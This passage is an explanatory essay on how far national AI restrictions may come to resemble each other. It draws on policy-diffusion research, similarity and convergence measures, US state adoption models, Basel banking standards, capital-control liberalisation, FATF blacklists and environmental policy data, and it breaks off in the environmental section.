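# How closely national AI restrictions will track each other: the evidence from policy diffusion

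## What does it mean for national rules to track each other, and how is that measured?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mostly one jurisdiction at a time, a jurisdiction being a country, state or bloc that makes its own binding rules. An AI restriction is a public rule that forbids, limits or attaches duties to building, supplying or using AI systems, such as a ban on some use, a licence requirement or a duty to report accidents. Political scientists who study how public rules spread distinguish policy diffusion from policy convergence. Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. Policy convergence means that policies become more similar over time, whatever the cause.

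Both terms concern a practical question. If one country restricts some use of AI, how much more likely is a second country to have the same restriction, or to have it within five years? A company deciding whether to build one version of a product or several needs to know this, and a reliable association is enough for that decision. A legislator may need to know something harder, which is whether passing the restriction at home would cause other countries to follow.

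Rules described as "the same restriction" can also differ considerably. In *Theoretical framework*, Holzinger and Knill separate three levels at which two countries' policies can match: presence (whether any rule on the problem exists), instrument (what kind of rule it is) and setting (how strict it is). If two countries both have rules on police use of face recognition, they match on presence. If one bans the practice and the other requires a court warrant, they differ on instrument. If both require a warrant, but one grants it for any offence and the other only for serious violence, they differ on setting. Holzinger and Knill expected similarity to be highest for presence and lowest for setting, because a match on setting normally requires a match on the other two levels, and a numerical limit can take any number of values.

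None of the three levels covers force, meaning how far a rule binds in practice, given its legal status, whom it reaches and whether anyone enforces it. Holzinger and Knill deliberately left effects out of their study because too many other things influence them, and they warned that the adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation. Most diffusion research also leaves out effects, so its findings are about the laws countries adopt.

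### Copying, common shocks and plain resemblance

When several countries adopt similar rules within a few years, there are at least three possible explanations. They may have influenced one another. They may have responded separately to a common shock, which is an event or problem that hits many governments at once. Or they may have such similar voters, courts and industries that they would have written similar laws anyway. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare a common shock to rain, which makes everyone on the street open an umbrella without learning it from anyone else. Holzinger and Knill give the example of ageing societies, which many countries face at the same time and many respond to by reforming their policies.

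Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, traces this difficulty to 1889, when the statistician Francis Galton commented on a paper that compared laws of marriage and descent across peoples. Galton asked how far the customs were independent of each other, since some tribes might have taken them from a common source. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem. A researcher who ignores copying will treat twenty copies of one law as twenty separate pieces of evidence about what makes countries legislate. Looking only for copying leads to the opposite error, because countries that responded independently to similar conditions will seem to have copied each other.

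Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, proposed taking independent choice as the null hypothesis. A researcher first tries to explain each country's decision from its own circumstances and from pressures common to all countries, and speaks of diffusion only if other countries' earlier choices still help to predict the decision. The pattern of adoption alone is not enough to establish diffusion. Simmons and colleagues show that the share of the world's countries that were democracies rose from under 30% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2000, following an S-shaped curve that began slowly, rose rapidly and then levelled off. Scholars associate this curve with diffusion, but it would also appear if each country had its own threshold for acting, most thresholds were close together, and a common pressure rose steadily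 past them.

Sometimes the text of a law shows that it was copied from another country. Gilardi relates that Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that the Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. The Mexican list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. Evidence this clear is rare, and most studies have to rely on timing and the pattern of who adopted after whom.

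Shocks and copying also occur together. Simmons and colleagues point out that a shock only presents governments with a problem, and that each government then decides how to respond, partly by watching the others. A serious AI accident could push many parliaments to act in the same year, and they could still borrow each other's drafts. Which of the two is at work hardly matters to the company in the example above, as long as shocks keep coming, but it matters a great deal to the legislator, because the first mover has no influence if the correlation comes entirely from common shocks.

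### Four ways in which one government's choice affects another's

Simmons and colleagues sort the possible influences into four mechanisms. In coercion, a powerful country or an international organisation changes a weaker country's incentives. The European Union, for example, admits new members only if they adopt its body of law. In competition, governments match their rivals to win or keep investment and export markets. A country that mainly exports coffee to Europe is more likely to sign a treaty protecting foreign investors once other countries that export coffee there have signed one.

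In learning, results abroad change what policymakers believe a policy will do. Supporters of a smoking ban in Switzerland could point to Italy, where a ban had gone smoothly in spite of the country's reputation for loose enforcement. In emulation, a government adopts a policy because its peers regard the policy as proper, more or less regardless of its effects. Governments with no intention of becoming democratic began to invite foreign election monitors once a refusal had come to look like an admission. (All four examples are in Gilardi's review.)

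These mechanisms would produce different patterns of AI restrictions. Through coercion, strong countries influence weak ones that depend on them. Competition occurs between economic equals and can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Policymakers can learn from a restriction's results only after it has been in force for some time, and they can draw the wrong lesson. Gilardi describes how Latin American governments admired Chile's 1981 pension privatisation for a dramatic rise in savings that turned out to have mainly other causes.

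Doubts about whether rules have force are strongest when countries adopt them through emulation. Simmons and colleagues cite research by David Strang and Patricia Chang on treaties of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards. Many countries ratified treaties that guaranteed welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. Economic pressure can have a similarly shallow effect. A study of labour rights that Gilardi reviews found that countries tended to protect workers better if their trading partners did, and the link was stronger for laws than for their implementation.

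Scholars do not fully agree on the list. Maggetti and Gilardi leave out coercion because, in their view, diffusion implies that no central actor coordinates the spread. Holzinger and Knill add the harmonisation of national law through treaties and bodies such as the EU, which they treat as a separate cause of convergence. The categories also overlap in practice. A government may accept a loan from the International Monetary Fund because it wants the attached conditions as cover for a reform it already favoured, but an outsider would record this as coercion.

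A more serious problem is telling the mechanisms apart in data. Maggetti and Gilardi examined 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and recorded which indicators each article used to detect each mechanism. Their counts follow.

| Indicator | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar position in a network, such as trade | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Geographic proximity | 10 | 11 | 3 |
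| Joint membership of organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of the policy elsewhere | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of previous adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Learning means that a policy's success elsewhere makes adoption more likely, yet only 18 of the 47 indicators that researchers used for learning measured success. Researchers used geographic proximity about equally often as evidence of learning and of emulation. Two researchers could therefore both find that countries follow their neighbours and take this as support for different theories. Maggetti and Gilardi compared articles published up to 2008 with later ones and found that measurement had become somewhat more consistent for learning and competition, but not for emulation.

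Maggetti and Gilardi accept that standard statistical designs can reliably show that countries' choices depend on one another, but they describe attempts to establish why as blunt. Evidence that a type of rule diffuses therefore deserves much more trust than a claim that it diffused through learning or competition, unless the study measured that mechanism directly.

### How similar are two countries?

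The simplest way to measure similarity, called pair similarity, is to take two countries at a time, go through a list of possible rules, and count the matches. Suppose the list has 20 possible AI restrictions. Countries A and B share 6 of them, A alone has another 4, B alone has another 2, and neither has the remaining 8.

| | B has it | B lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has it | 6 | 4 | 10 |
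| A lacks it | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

A and B agree on 14 restrictions out of 20, the 6 that both have and the 8 that neither has, so their agreement is 70%. If one looks only at the 12 restrictions that at least one of them has adopted, they share 6, and the overlap is 50%. The third figure is a correlation. For yes-or-no data it goes by the name of phi, and it multiplies the two kinds of match, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mismatch, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

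phi = (6 × 8 − 4 × 2) / √(10 × 10 × 8 × 12) = 40 / 98 = 0.41

Phi is 0 when knowing one country's rules doesn't help in guessing the other's, and 1 when the two lists match exactly. An observer who knows only that B has 8 of the 20 restrictions would put the chance of any one of them at 40%. That estimate should rise to 60% (6 out of 10) if the observer learns that A has the restriction, and fall to 20% (2 out of 10) if A lacks it. With a true correlation of 0.7 between two countries that each have 10 of the 20 restrictions, the chances would be 85% and 15%.

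A reader who takes "70% similar" for a correlation of 0.7 will greatly overestimate how well one country's restrictions predict the other's, because some agreement arises by chance. If A and B had picked their 10 and 8 restrictions independently, they would still agree on about half of the list. Agreement of 70% can even occur with a negative correlation. Suppose two countries each have 17 of the 20 restrictions and share 14, so that there is no restriction both lack. Agreement and overlap are then both 70%, but phi is −0.18, because both countries regulate almost everything and the gaps in one do not coincide with the gaps in the other.

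One weakness of phi is that it depends on which restrictions are on the list. If we add twenty restrictions that neither country has to the first example, agreement rises to 85% and phi to 0.58, even though neither country's rules have changed. The overlap stays at 50%. Another weakness is that phi cannot reach 1 unless the two countries have the same number of restrictions. With ten and eight on the original list, its maximum is 0.82. It is best to report all three figures, together with the list.

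Whether national rules appear to converge can depend on how we count pairs of countries in which neither has the rule. *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger, 2006) showed this with data on 40 environmental policies in 24 countries. When a pair counted as similar only if both countries had the policy, average similarity rose from 0.03 in 1970 to 0.65 in 2000. When pairs in which neither had the policy also counted as similar, average similarity in the same data fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

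Holzinger prefers the first method, which is reasonable for the purpose because these countries built up environmental law over the period. But its similarity score rises whenever adoption rises, even if the countries' choices are unrelated. Two governments that each adopt 80% of a list at random will share about 64% of it. The choice of method matters especially for AI because the field is young, and on any long list of conceivable restrictions, those that neither country has will tend to outnumber the rest. That choice alone could make a headline figure for the similarity of national AI rules very high or very low.

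The similarity of two countries' settings needs to be measured on a scale rather than as a yes or no. Holzinger scores a pair 1 if their limits are identical, 0 if their limits are the furthest apart in the sample, and in between according to distance otherwise. A researcher can then average the scores for presence, instrument and setting, but a single average across all three would hide the differences between them, which are the most important differences to track.

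### Are countries becoming more alike?

Convergence is a change over time, so measuring it requires data from at least two dates. Researchers use four main measures, each named after a Greek letter. An invented example shows how they work. Three countries cap the fine for breaking an AI rule at 8%, 4% and 3% of a company's turnover. Five years later, the caps are 8%, 6% and 7%.

Sigma-convergence is a fall in the spread across countries. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Here it falls from 0.43 to 0.12, so sigma-convergence is strong. The mean rises from 5% to 7%, so the convergence is upward.

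Beta-convergence means that laggards move faster than leaders. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2009), in *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?*, estimate it with a regression of each country's change on its starting level:

change in setting = c + β × (setting at the start) + error

β is reported so that a positive value indicates catching up. In the invented example, the leader did not move, the middle country rose by 2 points and the last one by 4, so the laggards were catching up.

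Gamma-convergence concerns rank. One takes every pair of countries and checks whether the stricter of the two is still the stricter one at the later date. With p pairs in the same order as before and q pairs in reversed order,

γ = (p − q) / (p + q)

A value of 1 means that no country has changed places, and lower values mean more movement. In the example only the second and third countries have swapped, which gives (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.33. Delta-convergence is a shrinking distance to a chosen model. If the model is the strictest country, the other two have narrowed their gaps from 4 and 5 points to 2 and 1. This is the natural measure of whether the world is moving towards a particular law, such as the EU's AI Act.

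All four measures show the same trend here because the example is simple, but they can differ. If a country at 4% jumped to 20% while another stayed at 8%, the country that started lower would have moved further, but the spread would have grown. Ranks can also change completely while the spread stays the same, so gamma-convergence actually measures mobility, and its name is somewhat misleading.

The spread of national rules is a fragile measure of convergence because a single country can reverse the result. Holzinger found that limits on sulphur in gas oil diverged across 17 countries between 1990 and 2000, with the coefficient of variation rising from 0.77 to 0.98. Without Bulgaria, it fell from 0.49 to 0.18. A country that adopts a lax limit as its first also increases the measured variation, although it has just moved from having no rule to having one. Plümper and Schneider (2009) noted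 that almost as many studies had rejected convergence as had supported it, and they argued that relying on variance is likely to lead researchers to wrong conclusions. When two studies disagree about whether a field of regulation has converged, it makes sense to check first whether they measured the same thing in the same countries.

### Who adopts next?

None of these measures gives the chance that a particular country will act in a particular year. For that, researchers use a hazard model. The hazard, h, is the probability that a jurisdiction adopts a policy in a given year, given that it has not adopted it already. The model makes this probability depend on who else has adopted so far. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, estimate it in this form, here without the subscripts and the error term:

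log( h / (1 − h) ) = η + ΠX + Σ βₖ pₖ

The left side is the log odds of adoption, a transformation that keeps the probability between 0 and 1. η is the policy's base rate, included because some laws spread faster than others everywhere. X represents the state's own features, such as income and population, and Π represents their weights. The last term represents diffusion. For each kind of resemblance k (being close by, having a similar population and economy, voting the same way, or being governed by the same party), pₖ measures how concentrated the adopters so far are among the states that resemble this one, and βₖ measures how strongly that concentration predicts adoption.

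The measure pₖ runs from −1 to +1 and compares the actual pattern of adoption with random scatter. For example, a state might lack a law that 16 of the other 47 states have. DellaVigna and Kim count the closest third of states, 15 of them, as its neighbours. If 5 of the 16 adopters are neighbours, which is about what chance would produce, pₖ is 0.01. If 10 are neighbours, which chance would almost never produce, pₖ is 0.998. DellaVigna and Kim scale every kind of resemblance this way, so they can compare the coefficients directly, which earlier work did not allow.

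Their data cover 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020 in the 48 contiguous states. Political scientists had assembled 549 of them in a database, and the other 53 are policies whose effects economists had thought worth studying. The laws fall into 20 subject areas, including education, abortion, guns and taxes. Up to the 1990s, the best predictor of a state passing a law was nearby states already having it, with a coefficient of 0.36 in the 1970s. Similarity in presidential voting added little (0.10 in the 1970s and 0.07 in the 1980s), and party control of the state government was an inconsistent predictor.

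After 2000, earlier adoption by states under the same party became the strongest predictor. Its coefficient was 0.64 for states in which one party held the governorship and both chambers, but states with divided government showed no such effect. Geography remained about as strong a predictor as before, at 0.42 in the 2010s, while similarity in voting rose to 0.48.

In the 2010s a state had on average about a 5% chance of adopting a given law in a given year. If the pattern of adoption among states under the same party goes from neutral to as favourable as possible, a coefficient of 0.64 nearly doubles the odds and raises that chance to about 9%. Over ten years, with everything else unchanged, the chance of adoption is roughly 61% instead of 40%. Even the best predictor in a very large dataset therefore leaves much uncertainty about any single state and any single law, although the states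 share a language, a constitution and a federal government. Sovereign countries have less in common, so the relationship is probably weaker among them.

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is one example of this change. After the programme began in 1966, a state's political leaning did not predict when it would join. The expansion under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 spread along party lines, although the federal government paid nearly the whole cost and Republican states had a larger share of residents who stood to benefit. This is evidence against the idea that states copy whatever suits their needs. DellaVigna and Kim found that party came to matter more both for policies that researchers had judged effective and for those they had judged ineffective.

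They also tested whether party control simply reflects what voters want. When they added survey measures of voters' policy views and data on migration between states, the coefficient on voting similarity after 2000 fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the coefficient on party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. They read this as a sign of top-down influence.

The hazard estimates are descriptive, and DellaVigna and Kim explicitly give them no causal interpretation. A state may adopt a policy after its neighbours because it learned from them, because the same lobbyist visited all of them, or because their residents wanted the same thing. The model produces the same coefficient in each case. This is again the common shock problem, and a larger sample does not remove it.

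DellaVigna and Kim offer one causal estimate, from states that switched from divided to single-party government. Since 1990, such a switch has raised the yearly probability of adopting a law that leans toward the party taking control, relative to one that leans the other way, by about 2 percentage points over the following four years. It made no difference to neutral laws, and they found no comparable effect for 1950 to 1989. This is evidence that party control affects a state's own laws, but it does not establish that one state's law causes another's. Two states under the same party may pass the same bill because a national organisation wrote it for both, and DellaVigna and Kim name such "copy-and-paste" legislation among the explanations still to be examined.

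The main database records whether a state adopted a law and in which year, but not how strict the law was (the level of a minimum wage, for instance) or whether the state later repealed it. The coefficients therefore measure only adoption, and a state that enacts a demanding law counts the same as one that enacts a token version.

Speed of adoption can mislead in a similar way. Laws introduced since 2000 have spread faster than earlier ones because a larger share reach 11 to 20 states within ten years, but the share that reaches more than 20 has not grown. A fast start among like-minded governments is therefore weak evidence that the rest will follow.

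The most uncomfortable result for forecasting AI restrictions from older fields is that the predictors of adoption changed over time. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of an imaginary law that California introduces in 2000. The law spreads mainly through the western states with the coefficients of the 1990s, but with those of the 2010s it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. Even a forecaster who had carefully fitted the model to decades of data would have predicted the wrong states. AI doesn't have decades of data, and estimates from the first few adoptions are unstable.

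## How closely did financial rules converge?

Data on bank regulation show the content of rules in more detail than the American state data do, because the international banking standards come in separate parts and regulators have reported which parts they use. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the world's largest financial centres, writes these standards. They have no legal force of their own, and countries outside the committee have no obligation to follow them, but many do. The standards are therefore a fair test of how far rules written by a few powerful jurisdictions spread without a treaty.

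### Bank capital standards outside the Basel Committee

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and can absorb losses. Basel I (1988), the first standard, required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. By the late 1990s, more than 100 countries outside the committee had based their banking rules on it. Basel II (2004) kept the 8% but offered a choice of methods for weighing risk, the most advanced of which let banks use their own models. It also added guidance for supervisors and requirements to publish information. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee agreed on Basel III, which requires better-quality capital, requires banks to hold assets they can sell quickly, and adds tools against risks to the whole banking system. The standards also grew longer, from about 30 pages for Basel I to more than 300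 for Basel II and more than 600 for Basel III.

*The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) divides Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight. It uses surveys of regulators to find which components 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee had put into final rules by 2015. Some of its counts follow.

| Rule | Jurisdictions with it (of 100) |
|---|---|
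| **Any part of Basel II** | 71 |
| Capital for credit risk (borrowers who do not repay) | 59 |
| Capital for operational risk (such as failed internal systems) | 57 |
| Capital for market risk (falling prices) | 38 |
| Banks may use their own models for at least one risk | 19 |
| **Any part of Basel III** | 41 |
| Stricter definition of capital | 34 |
| Capital buffer to draw on in bad times | 24 |
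| Enough saleable assets for 30 days of stress | 21 |
| Extra capital during credit booms | 16 |
| Extra rules for nationally important banks | 15 |
| Cap on total borrowing relative to capital | 13 |
| Capital for risks from trading partners | 10 |
| Extra rules for globally important banks | 1 |

Basel II had spread very widely, counting every jurisdiction that had adopted at least one of its ten components. But the average jurisdiction had adopted only 3.52 of the ten, and 1.34 of the eight components in Basel III. These averages include jurisdictions that had adopted nothing. Among adopters, the averages were about five of ten and three of eight. Only 15 jurisdictions had adopted eight or more components of Basel II.

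The similarity measures from the previous section give very different results depending on which row of the table counts as "the rule". If we draw two of the 100 jurisdictions at random, the chance that both have some part of Basel II is 50%. The chance that both let banks use their own models is 3%. Agreement, which also counts pairs where neither has the rule, rises from 58% to 69%, because most jurisdictions have no rule on models. A count of countries with "an AI law" would be the same kind of figure as the 71 in the first row, so a company could not infer from it that its duties in two of those countries were alike.

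The data come from regulators' voluntary answers, which nobody outside checked systematically, although spot checks against national law found them generally accurate. Regulators who had adopted the standards were probably more likely to reply, so the standards may have spread even less than reported. The Basel III figures also describe an early stage, since another 40 jurisdictions had begun work on it. Timing does not explain the limited spread of Basel II, which was more than ten years old. Its adoption had levelled off, and the number of jurisdictions that allowed banks to use their own models had not risen since 2010.

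### Why regulators adopted some parts and left others

Jones and Zeitz found little evidence that governments avoided the parts of the Basel standards that would cost their banks most. How much capital a country's banks already held did not predict adoption, and the capital requirements were among the most widely adopted components. Banks in many developing countries already hold more capital than the Basel minimum, partly because their business is volatile and partly because their regulators require it. More than a third of African regulators set higher capital requirements than Basel II and III do. A country can therefore be counted as a non-adopter and still require more capital than countries counted as adopters.

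Complexity is a better explanation. A supervisor who lets banks use their own risk models must be able to check the models and credibly threaten to withdraw permission. The simpler method for credit risk depends on credit rating agencies, which in many countries rate only the largest companies or do not operate at all. Without ratings, the risk weights are much the same as under Basel I, so there is little reason to switch. In a survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, supervisors in emerging and developing economies named the shortage of skilled staff as their most important constraint.

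The statistical results fit this account fairly well. The most reliable predictor of adoption was the size of the financial sector, measured by credit to private borrowers. An increase of one standard deviation in this credit (39% of GDP) was associated with about two more components of Basel II in 2008, and the same increase in the World Bank's index of regulatory quality with one more. The number of supervisors per bank made no difference, but regulators seem to have counted their staff in incompatible ways (New Zealand reported 7 and China 16,546). With small samples and many gaps in the data, Jones and Zeitz mostly tested one factor at a time alongside the size of the financial sector, so these effects cannot simply be added together.

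Banks' own interests mattered too. Countries with at least one bank operating abroad adopted 1.15 more components of Basel II by 2008 and 0.76 more of Basel III by 2015 than other countries. Host countries may ask whether a foreign bank's home regulator meets the Basel standards before they let the bank in, and a good reputation helps even where they don't ask. An official of India's central bank argued in 2015 that any departure from global standards would put Indian banks at a disadvantage. In Malaysia and Thailand, by contrast, powerful family-owned banks opposed the disclosure rules because these would have exposed heavy lending to related companies.

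### Which countries do regulators follow?

Madagascar and Colombia each had six foreign-owned banks in 2008. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, all of which had made considerable progress with Basel II. Madagascar's came from France but also from Mauritius and Mali, where adoption was much lower. Colombia had adopted six of the ten components and Madagascar one. Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, tested whether this pattern holds generally, so that what matters is which countries a regulator has ties to, and not how open its economy is. In simplified form, they estimated

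components adopted = a + Σ ρₖ × (average adoption among the countries with tie k) + controls

Each ρₖ measures how strongly a country's adoption is associated with adoption a year earlier among the countries to which it has one kind of tie. A country could be tied to the home countries of foreign banks operating within its borders, to the countries where its own banks operate, to countries whose supervisors meet its own in an international network, or to countries with the same credit rating, which compete with it for investors. The model also included trading partners, to check that banking ties were not just a proxy for trade.

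Among 96 countries outside the Basel Committee in 2008, a country tended to have more components of Basel II if the countries where its banks operated, or the fellow members of its supervisory networks, had more. One more component on average in the countries where its banks operated went with 0.57 more at home. One more on average among fellow network members went with 1.09 more. Ties through incoming foreign banks, competition for capital and trade had no statistically significant effect once the model included all five kinds of tie.

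The network coefficient is suspiciously large, because a value above 1 means that a country more than matches a difference among its peers, and imitation should not produce that large an effect. Most of these networks are regional. Although Jones and Zeitz controlled for region, they cannot have removed every circumstance that neighbouring supervisors share, so some of the apparent influence is probably, again, the effect of common shocks.

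The results also changed within five years. In 2009 the committee admitted the remaining large economies of the G20, which left 65 mostly smaller countries in the 2013 sample. Among these, neither the foreign operations of a country's banks nor its supervisory networks had a significant effect, but competition for capital did. The adoption of three more components among countries with the same credit rating was associated with the adoption of 0.83 more at home. Jones and Zeitz attribute the change to the different set of countries, which is plausible, since few small economies have banks with large foreign operations. The predictors of adoption were thus no more stable here than among the American states.

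### Removing restrictions can spread as well

Over the same decades that Basel was adding requirements, governments were removing capital controls, which limit how investors may move money into and out of a country. *The Globalization of Liberalization* (Simmons and Elkins 2004) is the best-known attempt to explain why so many did this at about the same time. It covers policy changes both towards openness and back towards restriction, for the capital account, payments for trade, and exchange rates. Simmons and Elkins tested whether a government was more likely to switch to a policy when certain other governments already had it, after allowing for conditions at home.

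Economic competitors and cultural peers both mattered. For investment, competitors are countries that investors regard as similar risks, an idea the 2019 Basel research borrowed. Cultural peers include countries with the same main religion. Simmons and Elkins interpret the influence of cultural peers as a kind of learning, in which governments look for suitable models among countries they consider similar. It could also be emulation, and the data do not show which interpretation is right.

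According to *The diffusion of liberalization*, economic liberalisation spread along the same S-shaped curve as democracy, but the curve cannot show what drove it. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, summing up a book of studies on liberalisation, found that competition was strongest where investors can connect a policy directly to their returns, as with taxes, investor protection and capital controls. They doubted that governments had learned rationally from each other's results, because the necessary information is too hard to obtain. Investors can easily see whether they may take their money out of a country, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a supervisor understands a bank's risk models, so competition should do less to align rules on bank supervision.

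Domestic politics can strengthen the effect of other countries' choices. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether democracies are more or less likely than other states to open their capital accounts. *Does democracy promote capital account liberalization* proposes that the answer depends on what other countries do. Voters favour openness more when economic partners and cultural peers have open markets, and democratic governments respond to voters.

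A high correlation between two countries' AI rules can therefore come from joint deregulation as easily as from joint restriction, and a forecast that assumes adopted restrictions are permanent will miss any repeals.

### How a public list is supposed to change a country's laws

The Group of Seven large economies founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to coordinate the fight against money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as legitimate funds. Its members later extended its work to the financing of terrorism. The task force's recommendations are formally voluntary, but since 2000 it has published lists of jurisdictions that fall short of them. According to Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, the first list worked quickly. The task force reviewed 29 jurisdictions and listed 15. The biggest offshore financial centres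 on the list, the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama, soon met every demand. Ten others conceded enough to avoid sanctions, and only Nauru did not act in time.

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised this process, and the task force ended it in 2006, when no jurisdiction remained on the list. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* distinguishes two lists in the present system, which dates from 2010. The grey list is for countries that have promised to fix their deficiencies under closer monitoring, and the black list is for countries that have done too little and are not cooperating. By 2020 the task force had called for countermeasures against only Iran and North Korea, so any financial penalty for the other countries had to come from elsewhere.

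It is supposed to come from banks, in a sequence of steps:

1. Assessors from other countries review a country's laws and report serious gaps, and the task force puts the country on a list.
2. Banks abroad treat the listing as a sign of risk. They check payments to and from the country more closely, charge more for them, or stop dealing with its banks.
3. Firms and individuals in the listed country face delays and higher costs, and they complain to their government.
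4. The government passes the missing laws, and the task force removes the country from the list.

Julia Morse, the political scientist who developed this account, calls it unofficial market enforcement. In a talk that UCLA put online, Morse stressed that the list contains no sanctions and so does not look coercive, and that the cost comes from how global banks use it.

### Do banks really punish listed countries?

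Morse (2019) reported in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones, and that the difference was larger for countries whose banks had closer ties abroad. Morse concluded that listing had significantly increased the number of states with such laws. Listing was also associated with a fall of about 15% in cross-border bank liabilities, which are mainly deposits and debt securities (the estimate was −0.157 on a logarithmic scale).

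Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-ran Morse's analysis of bank liabilities and found that missing data had removed most of the sample. Morse had data on 47 listed countries, but the statistical model dropped every quarter in which a country lacked a figure for any control variable, such as inflation or public debt. This left only 10 listed countries and 656 of 3,288 observations. Some of these countries had no remaining quarters off the list, so the model could not compare their liabilities before and after listing.

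Case-Ruchala and Nance then removed the control variables. In the small sample, the estimate hardly changed, at −0.148. With all 47 listed countries, it shrank to −0.029, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They repeated the analysis for foreign purchases of shares and bonds, which should react faster than deposits because investors can sell these assets within minutes, and again found no effect.

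This is strong evidence against the 15% figure, but weaker evidence that listing has no effect. Given its standard error, the full-sample estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%. The estimate for shares and bonds is so imprecise that it is compatible even with a fall of a quarter. The full-sample comparison also controls only for country and time. Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that the other controls made no difference in the small sample, but those controls might have mattered among the other 37 countries.

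Later tests on a more complete dataset, which added foreign direct investment and World Bank aid, also found no sign of financial harm. Records of payments between banks do show a narrower effect, with the number of payments from abroad falling by up to 10% after a country was put on the grey list. These results can both be true, because banks may turn away many small transfers, hurting the families and firms that depend on them, without much change in the total sum that foreigners keep in a country.

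Nershi found larger costs from the earlier blacklist, which began in 2000, by comparing each listed country with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of similar countries. In a third of cases, the listed country's GDP per person was lower than its twin's over the decade after listing. Poor countries were virtually unaffected, and richer ones with large service sectors lost most. That blacklist came with financial warnings and other sanctions from powerful members, so it may well have done more damage than the lists that Morse studied. But the decade included the 2008 crisis, which could have hit offshore financial centres harder than their twins for reasons unrelated to any list.

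Case-Ruchala and Nance do not dispute the effect on terrorist-financing laws, but they look for other explanations for it, because the penalty that governments would be avoiding is so hard to find. The most likely explanation is that officials expect harm whether or not it occurs. A German finance ministry official insisted that the lists were critical because countries feared the financial damage, but when asked for an example could only answer, "It's simply believed." Compliance staff, by contrast, said that banks consult many competing lists and buy detailed data on individual customers. A warning about a whole country adds little to that information.

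This is partly good news for legislators who want other countries to follow, because the threat of listing can change laws abroad even if markets barely punish listed countries. But this influence is fragile, since governments that conclude from experience that listing does little harm have less reason to comply next time.

### Passing a law and enforcing it

On paper, the campaign against money laundering is one of the most successful cases of convergence in any field. According to Nershi, 96% of states fully or largely meet the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Enforcement has been weaker. The rules also require banks and other firms to find out who their customers are, and leaked documents have repeatedly shown firms failing to do so. One leak from HSBC's Swiss bank revealed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

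Experiments allow a more systematic comparison, because researchers can approach firms in many countries with the same request. Nershi cites one by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman on anonymous incorporation, or setting up a company without revealing who owns it. Compliance with the identification rules was 30% in the United States and 52% in the United Kingdom, which put both among the worst performers even though they were two of the countries that did most to spread the rules. Lack of money or trained staff, which explains much of the patchy adoption of Basel II, cannot explain their low compliance.

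Nershi also measured enforcement through customers' behavior, using transaction records from cryptocurrency exchanges, where people trade digital currencies for ordinary money. New laws require these exchanges to apply stricter checks to transactions above certain amounts. Traders who want to avoid the checks can keep their transactions just below the threshold, so an unusual cluster of trades there is evidence of how people respond to the law. Nershi found that countries differed in how strictly they enforced the same requirement, and that official evaluations did not adequately capture these differences. The task force bases its lists on those evaluations, so a country can get off a list by passing new laws even if its firms change little.

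## How closely did environmental rules converge?

Environmental law has a longer record than the banking standards. Holzinger used data on 40 policies in 24 countries to show how much the counting method matters. Those data come from a project on whether industrialised countries' rules became more alike between 1970 and 2000, and why. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) give the project's main results in *Environmental Policy Convergence*. The countries were fourteen EU members, Norway, Switzerland, five formerly communist countries then preparing to join the EU, the United States, Japan and Mexico. Experts in each country reported which policies it had at the start of each decade, and the researchers checked the answers against existing databases.

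Average similarity across the 276 country pairs rose from 3.5% in 1970 to 56.1% in 2000, according to Knill, Holzinger and Arts in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the project's book. The 2008 article breaks these figures down. Each pair is compared on 89 items: the presence of all 40 policies, the instrument used for 28 of them and the setting for 21. Each item is worth up to one point, and a pair's similarity is its total as a percentage of 89. A pair scores nothing for a policy that neither country has.

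| Average pair similarity (%) | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | EU pairs only, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 89 items** | 4 | 14 | 29 | 56 | 64 |
| Presence | 3 | 12 | 30 | 65 | 74 |
| Instrument | 6 | 21 | 38 | 61 | 66 |
| Setting | 0 | 7 | 17 | 33 | 43 |
| Trade-related policies | 4 | 17 | 35 | 64 | 72 |
| Other policies | 4 | 7 | 16 | 38 | 44 |
| With a binding international standard | 4 | 26 | 45 | 67 | 82 |
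| Without one | 5 | 9 | 19 | 45 | 46 |

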